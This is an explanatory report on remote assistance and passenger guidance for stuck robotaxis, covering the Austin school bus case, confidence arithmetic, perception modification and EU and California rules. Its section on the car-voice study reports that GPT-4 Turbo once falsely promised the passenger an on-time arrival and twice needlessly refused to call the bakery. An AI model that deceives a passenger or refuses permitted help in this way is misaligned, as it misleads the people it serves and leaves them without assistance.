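The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. It applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California once in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

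The DMV's other incident involved a rolling roadblock on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that highway patrol officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The gap this creates ahead of them gives other workers time to remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol vehicles and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder before the police blocked it.

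In a rolling roadblock, police give drivers an order without a sign, hand signal or speech, and drivers have to infer it from the flashing lights and the way the police are driving. Software that looks only for cones and raised hands could treat the police vehicle like a slow lorry and overtake it if there was room. Hogan was confused by a first encounter with a rolling roadblock, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. A self-driving car could do the same by treating any emergency vehicle weaving across lanes as a reason not to overtake, even if it had not identified the manoeuvre.

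This also limits what a passenger or remote assistant should be able to approve. "Go round the slow car" is ordinary advice on a motorway, but the planner should reject it if the slow car is a police car with its lights on. The remote assistant may need a wide view to notice that the police car is weaving, since a single image might show only a police car in the next lane.

### Refusing a passenger

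Even if a driving model is trained to reject unsafe instructions, its designers still have to decide what the car should tell the passenger. Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) studied this in two steps in *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*. They first surveyed 50 people, including eight professional taxi drivers, about conflicts between drivers and passengers. Respondents described 157 conflicts, most of which came from different views of risk, such as whether the driver was going too fast or leaving too little distance. Passengers often tried to negotiate, and drivers gave in, refused or negotiated about equally often.

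The researchers then put people in a virtual car with no steering wheel. Each participant had to collect a birthday cake from a bakery that closed at 18:00. The clock in the car showed 17:57, and the navigation screen gave an arrival time of 18:02. The car was already driving at the speed limit and would not exceed it. Participants made six trips, each with a different kind of refusal:

- silence, with no spoken reply
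- a dominant reply that dismissed what the passenger wanted
- an evasive reply that made excuses or offered a distraction, such as music
- a transparent reply that asked about the urgency and explained the risks
- a motivating reply about the dangers of speeding or the benefits of keeping to the limit
- an appeal to social norms, such as the effect on friends and family

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced the spoken replies. It adapted them to the conversation for eight participants and kept repeating its first answer for the other six. The team had recruited 16 people but excluded two.

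Participants preferred the adaptive version, which they rated more useful and satisfying. Average frustration, on a scale from 1 to 21, was lower when the car was transparent (10.0) than when it stayed silent (16.4). Participants also rated the car's behaviour as more acceptable when it was transparent (3.3) than when it was silent (1.8). The evasive replies scored about as well overall as the transparent ones, so a pleasant distraction may also reduce annoyance. However, distraction is a poor choice for a stuck car because the passenger may have information that would help.

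After 72 of the 84 trips, participants said they would have preferred to take over. Most wanted control even when the car explained itself better, with 10 of the 14 saying so after the transparent replies, compared with 13 after silence. With so few participants, all aged 21 to 34, the study can't establish exactly how much each strategy helps. Participants also faced no real danger or speeding fines.

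Participants also tried to get round the refusal. One claimed to have an emergency, and someone said that the sign showed a higher limit. Five asked to go only slightly faster, such as by 2 or 5 km/h, or argued that the road was empty. If the whole trip was at 50 km/h, the bakery was about 4.2 km away. Driving at 55 km/h would have saved only about 27 seconds, and arriving by 18:00 would have required about 83 km/h. A car that gave these figures could show the passenger that driving slightly faster would not get them there on time.

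The most useful replies offered a legal way to solve the passenger's problem, such as calling the bakery. A car stuck at a red light might similarly offer a different route or let the passenger get out somewhere safe. If the passenger reports a medical emergency, the car cannot easily verify this, but it can contact the emergency services and a remote assistant straight away without running the light.

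The language model did not always reply sensibly. After a long argument, it once falsely promised that the car would arrive on time. Because the researchers had told it to act like a driver, it also twice refused to call the bakery, saying that calling while driving would be unsafe. In a real car, separate software should supply the arrival time, the reason for the refusal and the available alternatives, and the language model should only put them into words. Otherwise, it may promise a persistent passenger something that the planner will not do.

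## When guidance contradicts what the car perceives

When a passenger says "it's only a paper bag" and the perception system has classified the same object as solid, the car has to select which judgement to act on before it moves. If it always acts on its own perception, nobody can correct a false obstacle, but letting the person override it every time means that one human mistake can be enough to cause harm.

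The table applies both policies to the paper bag and to the school bus that a Waymo car passed in Austin after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

| Policy | Paper bag (the car is wrong) | School bus (the person is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust perception | The car stays stuck | The car keeps waiting, as it should |
| Always trust the person | The car drives over the bag and continues | The car passes the bus illegally |

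Better perception software will reduce false obstacles but probably not eliminate them. The software gives each possible object a confidence score and treats it as an obstacle if the score is above a threshold. Feiler and Diermeyer, in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (2021), explain why no threshold prevents both false obstacles and missed ones. Suppose a bag gets a score of 30 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the car stops for the bag. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it drives over the bag, but it would also drive into a concrete block with the same score. Because a missed object can cause a crash, designers have to choose a low threshold and accept some needless stops.

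People also make mistakes because they can't see the scene clearly. Schrank, Wilbrink and Oehl, of the German Aerospace Center, point out that remote assistants depend heavily on the car's video, and that bad weather, poor light, low resolution or an object in the way can make the scene harder to judge.

Whether a car should trust the assistant or its own perception depends on how much harm each mistake could do, as well as on which of the two is right more often. Even if assistants recognise a school bus's flashing lights 98 per cent of the time, a car that always obeys them will wrongly drive on in 20 of every 1,000 cases where the lights are flashing.

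### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the Austin case by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped.

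An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it, and nobody crashed.

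The car's first decision was therefore correct, and the assistant's answer undid it. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings, because they have not yet determined the probable cause. Their account also does not explain why the assistant answered "No". The image may have been poor, or the assistant may have misread a question about both the type of vehicle and its signals. Seeing four drivers go past may also have made the signals look inactive, although this would have been weak evidence, because by early March 2026 Austin's school district had reported thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, most of them by human drivers.

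The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because the car had stopped and several vehicles had passed the bus before the answer arrived. A delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden signals that had been active all that time.

Waymo's cars had also passed school buses when they had not received wrong advice. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced earlier incidents to a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they might be blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, almost two months before the January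 incident.

The update did not end the problem. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the update had worked. The review covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents, so it is unclear how many involved a remote assistant.

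Waymo says it has significantly improved how its cars behave near school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure because they miss violations that nobody recorded. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

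### What an onboard check can catch

The seven companies that wrote to Markey said their cars would ignore unsafe advice. This can work when the car itself detects the danger, as it did with the cyclist in Waymo's video.

The school bus was different because the car had asked about the very fact it needed for the check. Waymo has not published how its check works, but a simple version would go like this:

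1. The car stops because the bus's signals may be active, and asks an assistant.
2. The assistant answers "No", and the software records the signals as inactive.
3. The planner computes a trajectory past the bus.
4. The onboard check finds nobody in the way and, since it now treats the signals as inactive, no broken traffic rule.

The car breaks the law even though every step after the wrong answer works correctly. The check can catch the mistake only if it uses evidence other than the answer.

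| Onboard check | What it uses | Would it stop the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | The positions and predicted movements of road users | Only if it detects someone in or near the path |
| Rule check based on the answer | "The signals are inactive" | No |
| Rule check based on the car's first estimate | "The signals are probably active" | Yes, but it would also reject every correct "no" |
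| Rule check with separate evidence | For example, a radio alert from the bus | Yes, if the bus sends one |

The third check brings back the policy of always trusting perception. If the car rejects every answer that contradicts its first estimate, there is no point in asking a person for guidance.

Waymo's recall report shows the limits of the first check. The company pointed out that its cars had hit nobody while passing school buses, and that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions had kept working fully. But drivers must stop for a school bus even when no child is visible, because a child may step out from behind it. A collision check can react only once the car has detected the child or predicted that someone will appear. Claims Journal reports that in another of the Austin incidents, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the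 street.

A collision check can also be too strict. If it uses the same list of objects as the planner, it will reject a correct suggestion to drive over the paper bag, because the list still includes the bag as a solid object. The same check can still let the car pass the bus.

### How sure the car should be

The car can combine its own perception with the person's answer instead of choosing between them. Suppose it estimates a 70 per cent chance that a school bus's signals are active and asks an assistant whether they are. Suppose also that assistants say "no" 2 per cent of the time when the signals are active and 97 per cent of the time when they are not.

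In 1,000 situations like this, the signals are active in 700, and assistants wrongly say "no" in 14 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 300, and assistants say "no" in 291. The car therefore hears "no" 305 times, and in 14 of them the signals are active:

P(active | "no") = (0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.97) = 0.014 / 0.305 ≈ 4.6%

Whether 4.6 per cent is low enough depends on what could go wrong. Suppose passing an active bus is C times as bad as waiting needlessly behind an inactive one. If p is the probability that the signals are active, the car should drive on only when:

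p × C < 1 − p, or p < 1 / (1 + C)

If C is 1,000, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. After a single "no", the risk is still about 46 times that limit, so the car should keep waiting.

A second assistant could help. If the two assistants' mistakes are independent, both will wrongly say "no" in only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of active cases. But if sun glare hides the lights from the camera, both may make the same mistake. Suppose half of all wrong "no" answers come from images that would mislead anyone.

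| Answers received | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One "no" | 4.6% |
| Two "no" answers with independent mistakes | 0.099% |
| Two "no" answers, with half of all mistakes caused by a misleading image | 2.4% |
| Two "no" answers, with the second assistant always repeating the first | 4.6% |

Two independent answers only just meet the limit. If assistants missed active signals 2.1 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, the risk after two answers would be 0.109 per cent, and the car should still wait.

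When an image is misleading, the car needs different evidence, such as another camera angle, rather than more people looking at the same image. In the example, 1 per cent of active buses appear in an image that misleads everyone, so the risk can't fall below about 2.3 per cent, however many assistants say "no". Asking a second assistant without revealing the first answer would help only with careless mistakes, not with a hidden light.

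The result also depends on the car's first estimate. If the car starts out 95 per cent sure that the signals are active, one "no" still leaves a 28 per cent chance that they are. A car that keeps only the answer would treat both cases alike.

The same arithmetic can favour moving when the possible harm is smaller. Suppose the car is 70 per cent sure that the paper bag is solid, and the passenger is as reliable as the assistant in the example. After the passenger says it is a bag, the chance that it is solid falls to 4.6 per cent. If the car would creep forward at walking pace, its designers might consider hitting a solid object only 10 times as bad as staying stuck. The car could then move whenever the chance of a solid object was below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the passenger's one answer would be enough to let it move.

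Advice to stop needs much less support than advice to go. If one assistant says the signals are active and another says they are not, the chance that they are active is still about 61 per cent, so the car should wait. Waiting also makes more sense behind a school bus than behind a paper bag, because the bus will eventually fold in its stop arms and drive away, while the bag may stay where it is.

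### Correcting the perceived scene

A person can also help by correcting what the car perceives, without ordering it to move. Feiler and Diermeyer call this perception modification. They argue that when a clear path exists but the planner cannot find it, the fault is probably in perception. If the car mistakes a paper bag for a solid obstacle and a person only draws a path through it, the fault remains, and the car may stop again when it reaches the bag.

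Their system places an extra piece of software between perception and planning. The operator sees the car's video, planned trajectory and list of objects. The screen also shows an occupancy grid, a map that divides the road into small cells and marks which ones contain something. To free the car, the operator goes through these steps:

1. The operator clicks points on the road to draw a shape around the false obstacle.
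2. The software marks everything it has detected inside the shape as "ignored".
3. The planner computes a new trajectory, and the operator sees it while the car remains stationary.
4. The operator confirms the change, and the car drives.
5. If the marked area becomes unsafe, the operator withdraws the change.

Outside the marked area, the car still uses its own perception. Marking an area is therefore a narrower override than raising the distance limit in the manhole simulation, which let the planner drive through anything up to a certain point. The preview also gives the operator another chance to notice a mistake. An operator who has just marked a bus's signals as inactive might reconsider after seeing the planned trajectory pass the bus.

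Feiler and Diermeyer tested the system in simulation with false obstacles in the object list, in the occupancy grid and in both. They also placed a false obstacle 1 metre in front of a real one and, in the last test, used only a real obstacle. The operator freed the car whenever it had stopped needlessly and recognised when a stop was justified. It is important to test both the object list and the grid because a car can stay stuck if the software removes the bag from the list but leaves its cells marked as occupied in the grid.

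These were basic tests of whether the idea works. The simulated car drove only in a straight line, adjusting its speed, and the setup did not include mobile network delay. The results don't show how often an ordinary operator would wrongly dismiss a real obstacle. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) has since extended the concept.

The marked area creates a risk because the operator is responsible for noticing if a child runs into it and withdrawing the change. Suppose the car is moving at 10 km/h, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the network adds 0.3 seconds. The car travels 5 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 1.4 metres if its own software reacts in half a second. It would be safer for the car to ignore only the object the operator identified and keep reacting to anything that enters the area later. This is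 easier with a list of objects than with an occupancy grid, which records a cell as occupied whether it contains a bag or a child.

According to Majstorović and colleagues, the operator can also mark an area as an obstacle rather than as free space. A remote assistant could use this to keep the car out of wet concrete that the car's perception system had classified as ordinary road.

Nick, Käppler and Deml's *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (2026) compares a simpler version of perception modification with two ways of giving the car a path. In this version, the person only has to label the supposed obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object. Eighteen people handled requests from six recorded street scenes.

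| Method | Workload (1 to 21) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | 5.0 | 28 s |
| Drawing a path | 6.9 | 34 s |
| Placing waypoints | 6.2 | 36 s |

The differences in time could be due to chance. The overall workload score was significantly lower for perception modification, although Nick and colleagues' abstract describes the three methods as similar. Choosing one of three labels still took 28 seconds, which suggests people spent most of that time understanding the scene. The study measured speed, workload and usability, but not how often participants chose the wrong label, which matters most for a case like the school bus.

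*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes another way to keep a permission narrow. The car proposes a path and shows the operator which of its normal operating limits the path would exceed. In one simulated scene, the only path round an obstacle required changes to two limits, which appeared as icons on the operator's screen. This method is better suited to a real obstacle that the car can drive round than to a false one like the paper bag.

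None of these methods can detect a wrong change. If an assistant labels active signals as inactive, the car will pass the bus just as it did after the answer "No". Perception modification also needs a separate list or map for a person to edit. Feiler and Diermeyer note that systems that go straight from sensor data to driving commands generally lack one, so the method would be difficult to use with many language-conditioned driving models.

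### Better evidence, lower speed and emergency braking

A car can sometimes settle a disagreement by looking from another position. A bag half a metre wide spans about 1.4 degrees of the camera's view from 20 metres away and 5.7 degrees from 5 metres, so it covers about 16 times as many pixels in the closer image. The car may also see the bag move in the wind or see under one edge. If the car sends the closer image to a second assistant, that person is less likely to repeat a mistake caused by the more distant image.

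Creeping forward is a poor way to check on a school bus, because the law requires the car to stay stopped while the bus's signals are active. The car could instead compare images from several cameras over a few seconds. Flashing lights may be off in one frame and on in the next, so a short video is much better evidence than a single image. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has been working with Austin's school district to test the buses' lighting patterns, and these tests could help both the software and the remote assistants.

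Evidence from outside the car would help more. School Bus Fleet also describes Safety Cloud, a HAAS Alert product that lets school buses send warnings to approaching vehicles. Suppose such a warning reaches the car in 95 per cent of cases where a bus's signals are active, and in 1 per cent of cases where they are not. If one assistant has said "no" and the car has received no warning, the chance that the signals are active falls from 4.6 to 0.24 per cent. That is still above the 0.1 per cent limit, but only a tenth of the risk left by two assistants who may share a misleading image. This works only for buses with the equipment, because the lack of a warning from any other bus is not evidence that its signals are off.

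Limiting the car's speed reduces the harm if it relies on the wrong source. Waymo used this approach in its recall for freeway construction zones. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

The table shows how far a car travels before it stops, assuming it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

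| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2 m |
| 20 km/h | 5 m |
| 30 km/h | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 21 m |

A low speed limit is useful whenever a person has overruled the car's perception. If a child steps out 6 metres ahead, for example, the car can stop in time at 20 km/h but not at 30. However, a child who steps out 1 metre ahead is in danger even at 10 km/h, and driving slowly does not make it legal to pass a school bus.

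Emergency braking should stay on while the car follows guidance, but it needs an exception for the object the person has corrected the car about. Otherwise, the car will brake for the paper bag every time it gets close. The exception should apply only to that object and end once the car has passed it. If a dog then runs out from behind the broken-down car, emergency braking will work as usual.

A second system that uses different sensors could also make the exception safer. Suppose the cameras mistook the bag for a concrete block, and the passenger corrected the mistake. If the lidar then measures a hard, flat surface that stays still in a strong wind, the car has a new reason to stop and ask again. Getting the same camera result again would not be a new reason, because the passenger has already corrected it.

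A company can also avoid some of these disagreements by changing where and when its cars drive. Koopman says that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students, and that Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep away from stopped buses. A detour might add a few minutes to a trip, but nobody would need to tell the car whether a bus's lights were flashing.

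## Who may authorise the car to move, and who is responsible

A stuck car that has entered a minimal risk condition may still need permission to move, even after it has found a safe way past an obstacle. Kröger and Brettin quote the EU requirement that the car's self-checks, an operator, or both must confirm that the cause of that condition "is no longer present".

This wording suits a car that stopped for heavy rain, but it is awkward for one that stopped for an obstacle. If the car stopped for what it took to be a solid object in the left-hand lane, a person can confirm that the object was only a bag. But if it stopped for the broken-down car in front, that car will still be there when the self-driving car is ready to go round it, and the rule, taken literally, would keep the self-driving car in place until a tow truck arrived. It makes more sense to treat the lack of a safe path as the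 cause of the stop, so that the cause is removed once a safe path is found.

### From the stop to moving off

Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons why a car might enter a minimal risk condition. Seventeen can arise in the conditions the car was built for, such as a hardware fault, a lost radio connection, sudden ice or an object on the road. Four involve reaching or exceeding the limits of those conditions. The other six are things the designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaviour by passengers. The list does not show how common each cause is.

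The operator's tasks in their account amount to five steps:

1. Find the cause, using the car's data, its cameras and, if necessary, a conversation with the passengers.
2. Confirm that the cause has gone. Rain may stop, but a broken sensor will not repair itself.
3. Check the car's health, including its backup systems. A car that has lost one of two power supplies may still drive, but another failure could leave it without power.
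4. Choose whether to rejoin traffic, move to a safer place or stay put.
5. Monitor the manoeuvre, and return the car to normal operation only when the problem is solved.

The health check has a weakness, because most of the information comes from the car that may be faulty. If a side camera has failed, the operator can't use it to check the lane beside the car. Kröger and Brettin therefore expect operators to need other sources, such as technical services, when the car can't supply reliable data.

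### Working through a motorway stop

To explore these decisions, Kröger and Brettin used "scenario trees", which start with a cause and branch on yes-or-no questions until they reach an outcome. They built trees for five causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They also discuss how the decision depends on where the car has stopped. The table shows a small tree based on that discussion, for a car that stops on a motorway because a sensor has failed.

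| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the car in a traffic lane? | Treat the case as urgent | Take more time, as the hard shoulder is usually safer |
| Has the fault cleared? | Consider continuing the trip | Look for a safer place to stop |
| Can the car still reach a safer place? | Compare the risks of moving and staying | Keep it still and send help |
| Is moving less risky than staying? | Move it | Keep it still and send help |

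The last question is the hardest. The connection could fail halfway through the move, or the faulty car could swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse. Drivers who have got used to steering round the stationary car may also be surprised when it moves.

If the car had stopped on the hard shoulder because of heavy rain, the operator would ask whether the rain had ended. Even if it had, rejoining fast traffic could be riskier than staying. A car needs a 64-metre gap to pull out into traffic moving at 50 km/h, and about 257 metres at 100 km/h.

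In most of the cases that Kröger and Brettin's group examined, the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Many trees ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system (ADS), which puts more responsibility on the operator. The trees don't include probabilities, so they can be used to find situations that need a rule but not to estimate how often those situations occur.

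Kröger and Brettin argue that existing rules cover the stop in some detail but leave the return to traffic largely unspecified. An operator may have to choose between leaving a car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping cars off roads where a minimal risk manoeuvre could leave an operator with that choice. For example, a car might avoid a long tunnel with no hard shoulder, even if it could normally drive through without trouble.

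### Whose authorisation counts

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows an on-board operator or a remote intervention operator to help a fully automated vehicle. Either may confirm a manoeuvre that the automated driving system (ADS) proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, either may also ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. Neither may drive, and the ADS continues to perform the whole driving task.

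At 6 km/h, a car takes 18 seconds to cover the 30 metres it might need to reach a hard shoulder, but 20 minutes to reach a motorway exit 2 kilometres away. The permission is therefore useful for clearing a lane, but hardly for driving to the next exit, which is one of the options Kröger and Brettin consider.

An on-board operator is a person inside the vehicle who has this role in the manufacturer's safety concept. A manufacturer may be able to give the role to a passenger, but it would have to explain how the vehicle guards against unauthorised interventions. An ordinary robotaxi passenger who says "go round it" does not have this role. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several other definitions but left both operators' powers unchanged.

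EU countries still make their own rules for operating these vehicles in traffic. In Germany, if the car requests another manoeuvre and the remote operator, called the technical supervisor, suggests one, the car carries it out only if the ADS accepts it. In Switzerland, according to Kröger and Brettin, only a driver at the scene may move the car out of a minimal risk condition if the ADS cannot.

The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving after a minimal risk condition, whereas the wording of the EU regulation appears to allow a self-check alone. For a car that stopped in a brief fog bank, the EU rule could save an operator's time. The ISO rule would have a person check the decision, but this adds little safety if that person routinely presses "continue".

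Britain's BSI Flex 1887 is a guide to human factors for remote operators and their organisations. It can help a company train and support its staff, but a guide like this does not give a passenger legal authority.

| Rules | Who can clear the car to move | Could a passenger's word be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | The ADS after a self-check, an operator, or both | Only if the manufacturer makes the passenger an on-board operator |
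| German rules | The technical supervisor, who approves or suggests a manoeuvre | No, unless the passenger is also the qualified supervisor |
| Swiss ordinance | The operator, or a driver at the scene if the ADS cannot move the car | No, unless the passenger has one of those roles |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person on board or elsewhere | Possibly, if the manufacturer gives the passenger that role |
| BSI Flex 1887 | Does not decide this | No |
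| California's rules | Staff, under a procedure the company describes to the regulator | No |

New UN rules may eventually make these arrangements more consistent. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two months earlier, the British research group WMG had pointed out that the draft used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only "remote termination". WMG asked for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN working group lists remote assistance among the topics the original versions of the regulations do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

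### California's rules

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a passenger much as SAE International does, as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger may enter a destination but may not operate or monitor the vehicle.

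This leaves the passenger of a stuck car one useful power, which is to change the destination. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes a feature that lets riders change their drop-off point during a trip. A rider who cannot authorise the car to cross a solid line could still choose a drop-off point that the car can reach without passing the broken-down van.

Emergency officials have much more authority. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it if the car has an override system, or make it move as the official directs. During a traffic stop, remote assistants may not move the car unless an officer tells them to. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit have had to certify that officials can reach informed staff within 30 seconds. Before that requirement took effect, one emergency crew waited 53 minutes during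 the San Francisco power cut.

The rules set different requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these requirements from testing to commercial services.

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid licence | Valid licence held for at least three years |
| Driving record | None specified | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash, plus ten years without a drink- or drug-driving conviction |
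| Individual permit from the DMV | Not required | Required |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic violation has also been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The notice names neither the passenger nor the remote assistant as the offender, even if the car broke the rule because of something one of them said.

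### Is a remote assistant driving?

Because the two columns in that table differ, the definition of driving matters. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its remote staff "provide guidance" and that the car is "always in charge" of the driving task. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that this does not settle whether the staff are driving, because someone can perform part of a task without being in charge of it. For example, an assistant who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done something a driver normally does.

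Waymo also described an assistant's information as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is only an input too, because a computer in a modern car combines the pedal's signal with others to set how much power goes to the wheels. The comparison is useful but limited, because a driver uses the pedal continuously, whereas an assistant may answer one question while the car is stationary and leave the timing of the move to the ADS.

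California's definitions give Koopman some support. A remote driver performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, which includes recognising and classifying objects. A remote assistant gives information when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, so the same answer about a traffic light could fit both definitions. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department aligned both definitions with SAE International's after companies complained that its earlier draft did not match industry standards. SAE International classes its example of the empty bag as remote assistance, so the companies have the better case under that standard.

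Read very literally, the definition of a remote driver also covers a Waymo rider who sounds the horn from the back seat. Waymo lets riders do this, and California counts it as part of the driving task, so the rider performs part of that task in real time without sitting in the driver's seat. The regulators presumably did not intend to require a permit for sounding the horn.

A more practical test is how much the car depends on the assistant's answer. If an assistant suggests a lane and the ADS can see a cyclist in it, the ADS still makes the decision that prevents a crash. If the answer is the only evidence the car uses, as it may have been when an assistant misjudged the school bus in Austin, the assistant has made the important decision. Companies could require assistants to have more experience before answering questions about traffic lights and school buses than questions about litter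 in the cabin. California's certification for each type of request would make this fairly easy to arrange.

### Licences, location and liability

If remote assistants are drivers, it matters whether they have a suitable licence and whether local authorities can hold them to account. Axios reports that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and the only one where a substantial share lacked a US driving licence.

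California requires remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence, but its section on their qualifications does not specify where the licence must be issued. A US licence would be some evidence that an assistant knows local signs and road markings, but not that they can judge a scene through a car's cameras, so training for the particular request matters more. An assistant's location also affects enforcement, because a state can more easily question or penalise someone who works within its jurisdiction.

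California's DMV holds the company mainly responsible. It can suspend or restrict a testing permit if an act or omission by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or other designees creates an unreasonable risk. Every remote assistant must belong to one of those groups, so a company cannot protect its permit by blaming an assistant's wrong answer. To deploy its cars, a manufacturer must also show that it has the insurance, bond or funds to pay court judgments for injuries, deaths and property damage its cars cause. These rules make victims more likely to be paid, but a court may still have to decide who was at fault.

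Koopman suggests that a Waymo car waiting for help might in effect switch from SAE Level 4, where the ADS drives without human supervision, to Level 2, where a person supervises. This would make the person's role clearer, but it could make violations harder to enforce in California. The state's violation notices cover cars in autonomous mode, when the ADS is performing the driving task, and a company could argue that a car was not in that mode while an assistant was helping it. Regulators who adopted Koopman's view would need to make sure the notices still applied.

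A passenger's position is different because the passenger does not work for the company. Suppose a passenger honestly mistakes a concrete block for a paper bag and tells the car, which then hits it. If the company had treated the remark as authorisation, it might try to blame the passenger, who had no training and could not see what the sensors had measured. It is fairer to treat the remark as evidence and leave the decision with the ADS, and therefore with the company. A passenger who lies about a red light to save time has a much weaker defence, but the company should have expected some passengers to try this.

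### Federal proposals in the United States

The United States has relied on voluntary federal guidance and companies' own safety assessments, whereas European authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey asked the federal regulator NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he planned to introduce a bill. The bill would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the acceptable network delay, and would require companies to report on their operations.

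NHTSA has since addressed particular failures in its July letter about emergency scenes and its November review of Waymo's school bus update, but neither sets a national standard for who may authorise a stuck car to move. California requires more disclosure. A company's safety case must include the average and maximum delay between its cars and its remote assistants. But the state does not limit the delay, so a company can report a long one if it describes how it tested that its operations can cope.

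### The records needed to assign fault

California requires a car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter, and the company must keep it for three years. Thirty seconds may be too short to include the car's request for help. In the manhole simulation, normal driving resumed 47 seconds after the request. If the car had crashed at that moment, a 30-second record would have included the operator's approval but not the request or most of the time the operator spent studying the scene.

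The requirement also applies only to collisions. The Austin car passed the school bus without hitting anyone, so the rule would not have required a recording even if the incident had happened in California. Companies with driverless testing permits must report immobilisations every month, including whether remote assistance was tried and how the car was moved, but the reports do not have to include the question or the answer.

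A fuller record would start when the car first detects that it is stuck and end when it has returned to normal driving. It would need to include the following:

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The car's request | The exact question, the time and the car's own estimate | Whether the question was clear and how unsure the car was |
| The person's view | The images on the screen and their delay | Whether the person could have known the right answer |
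| The answer | The words or command, the time, and the person's role and training | Whether the answer was wrong, late or beyond the person's authority |
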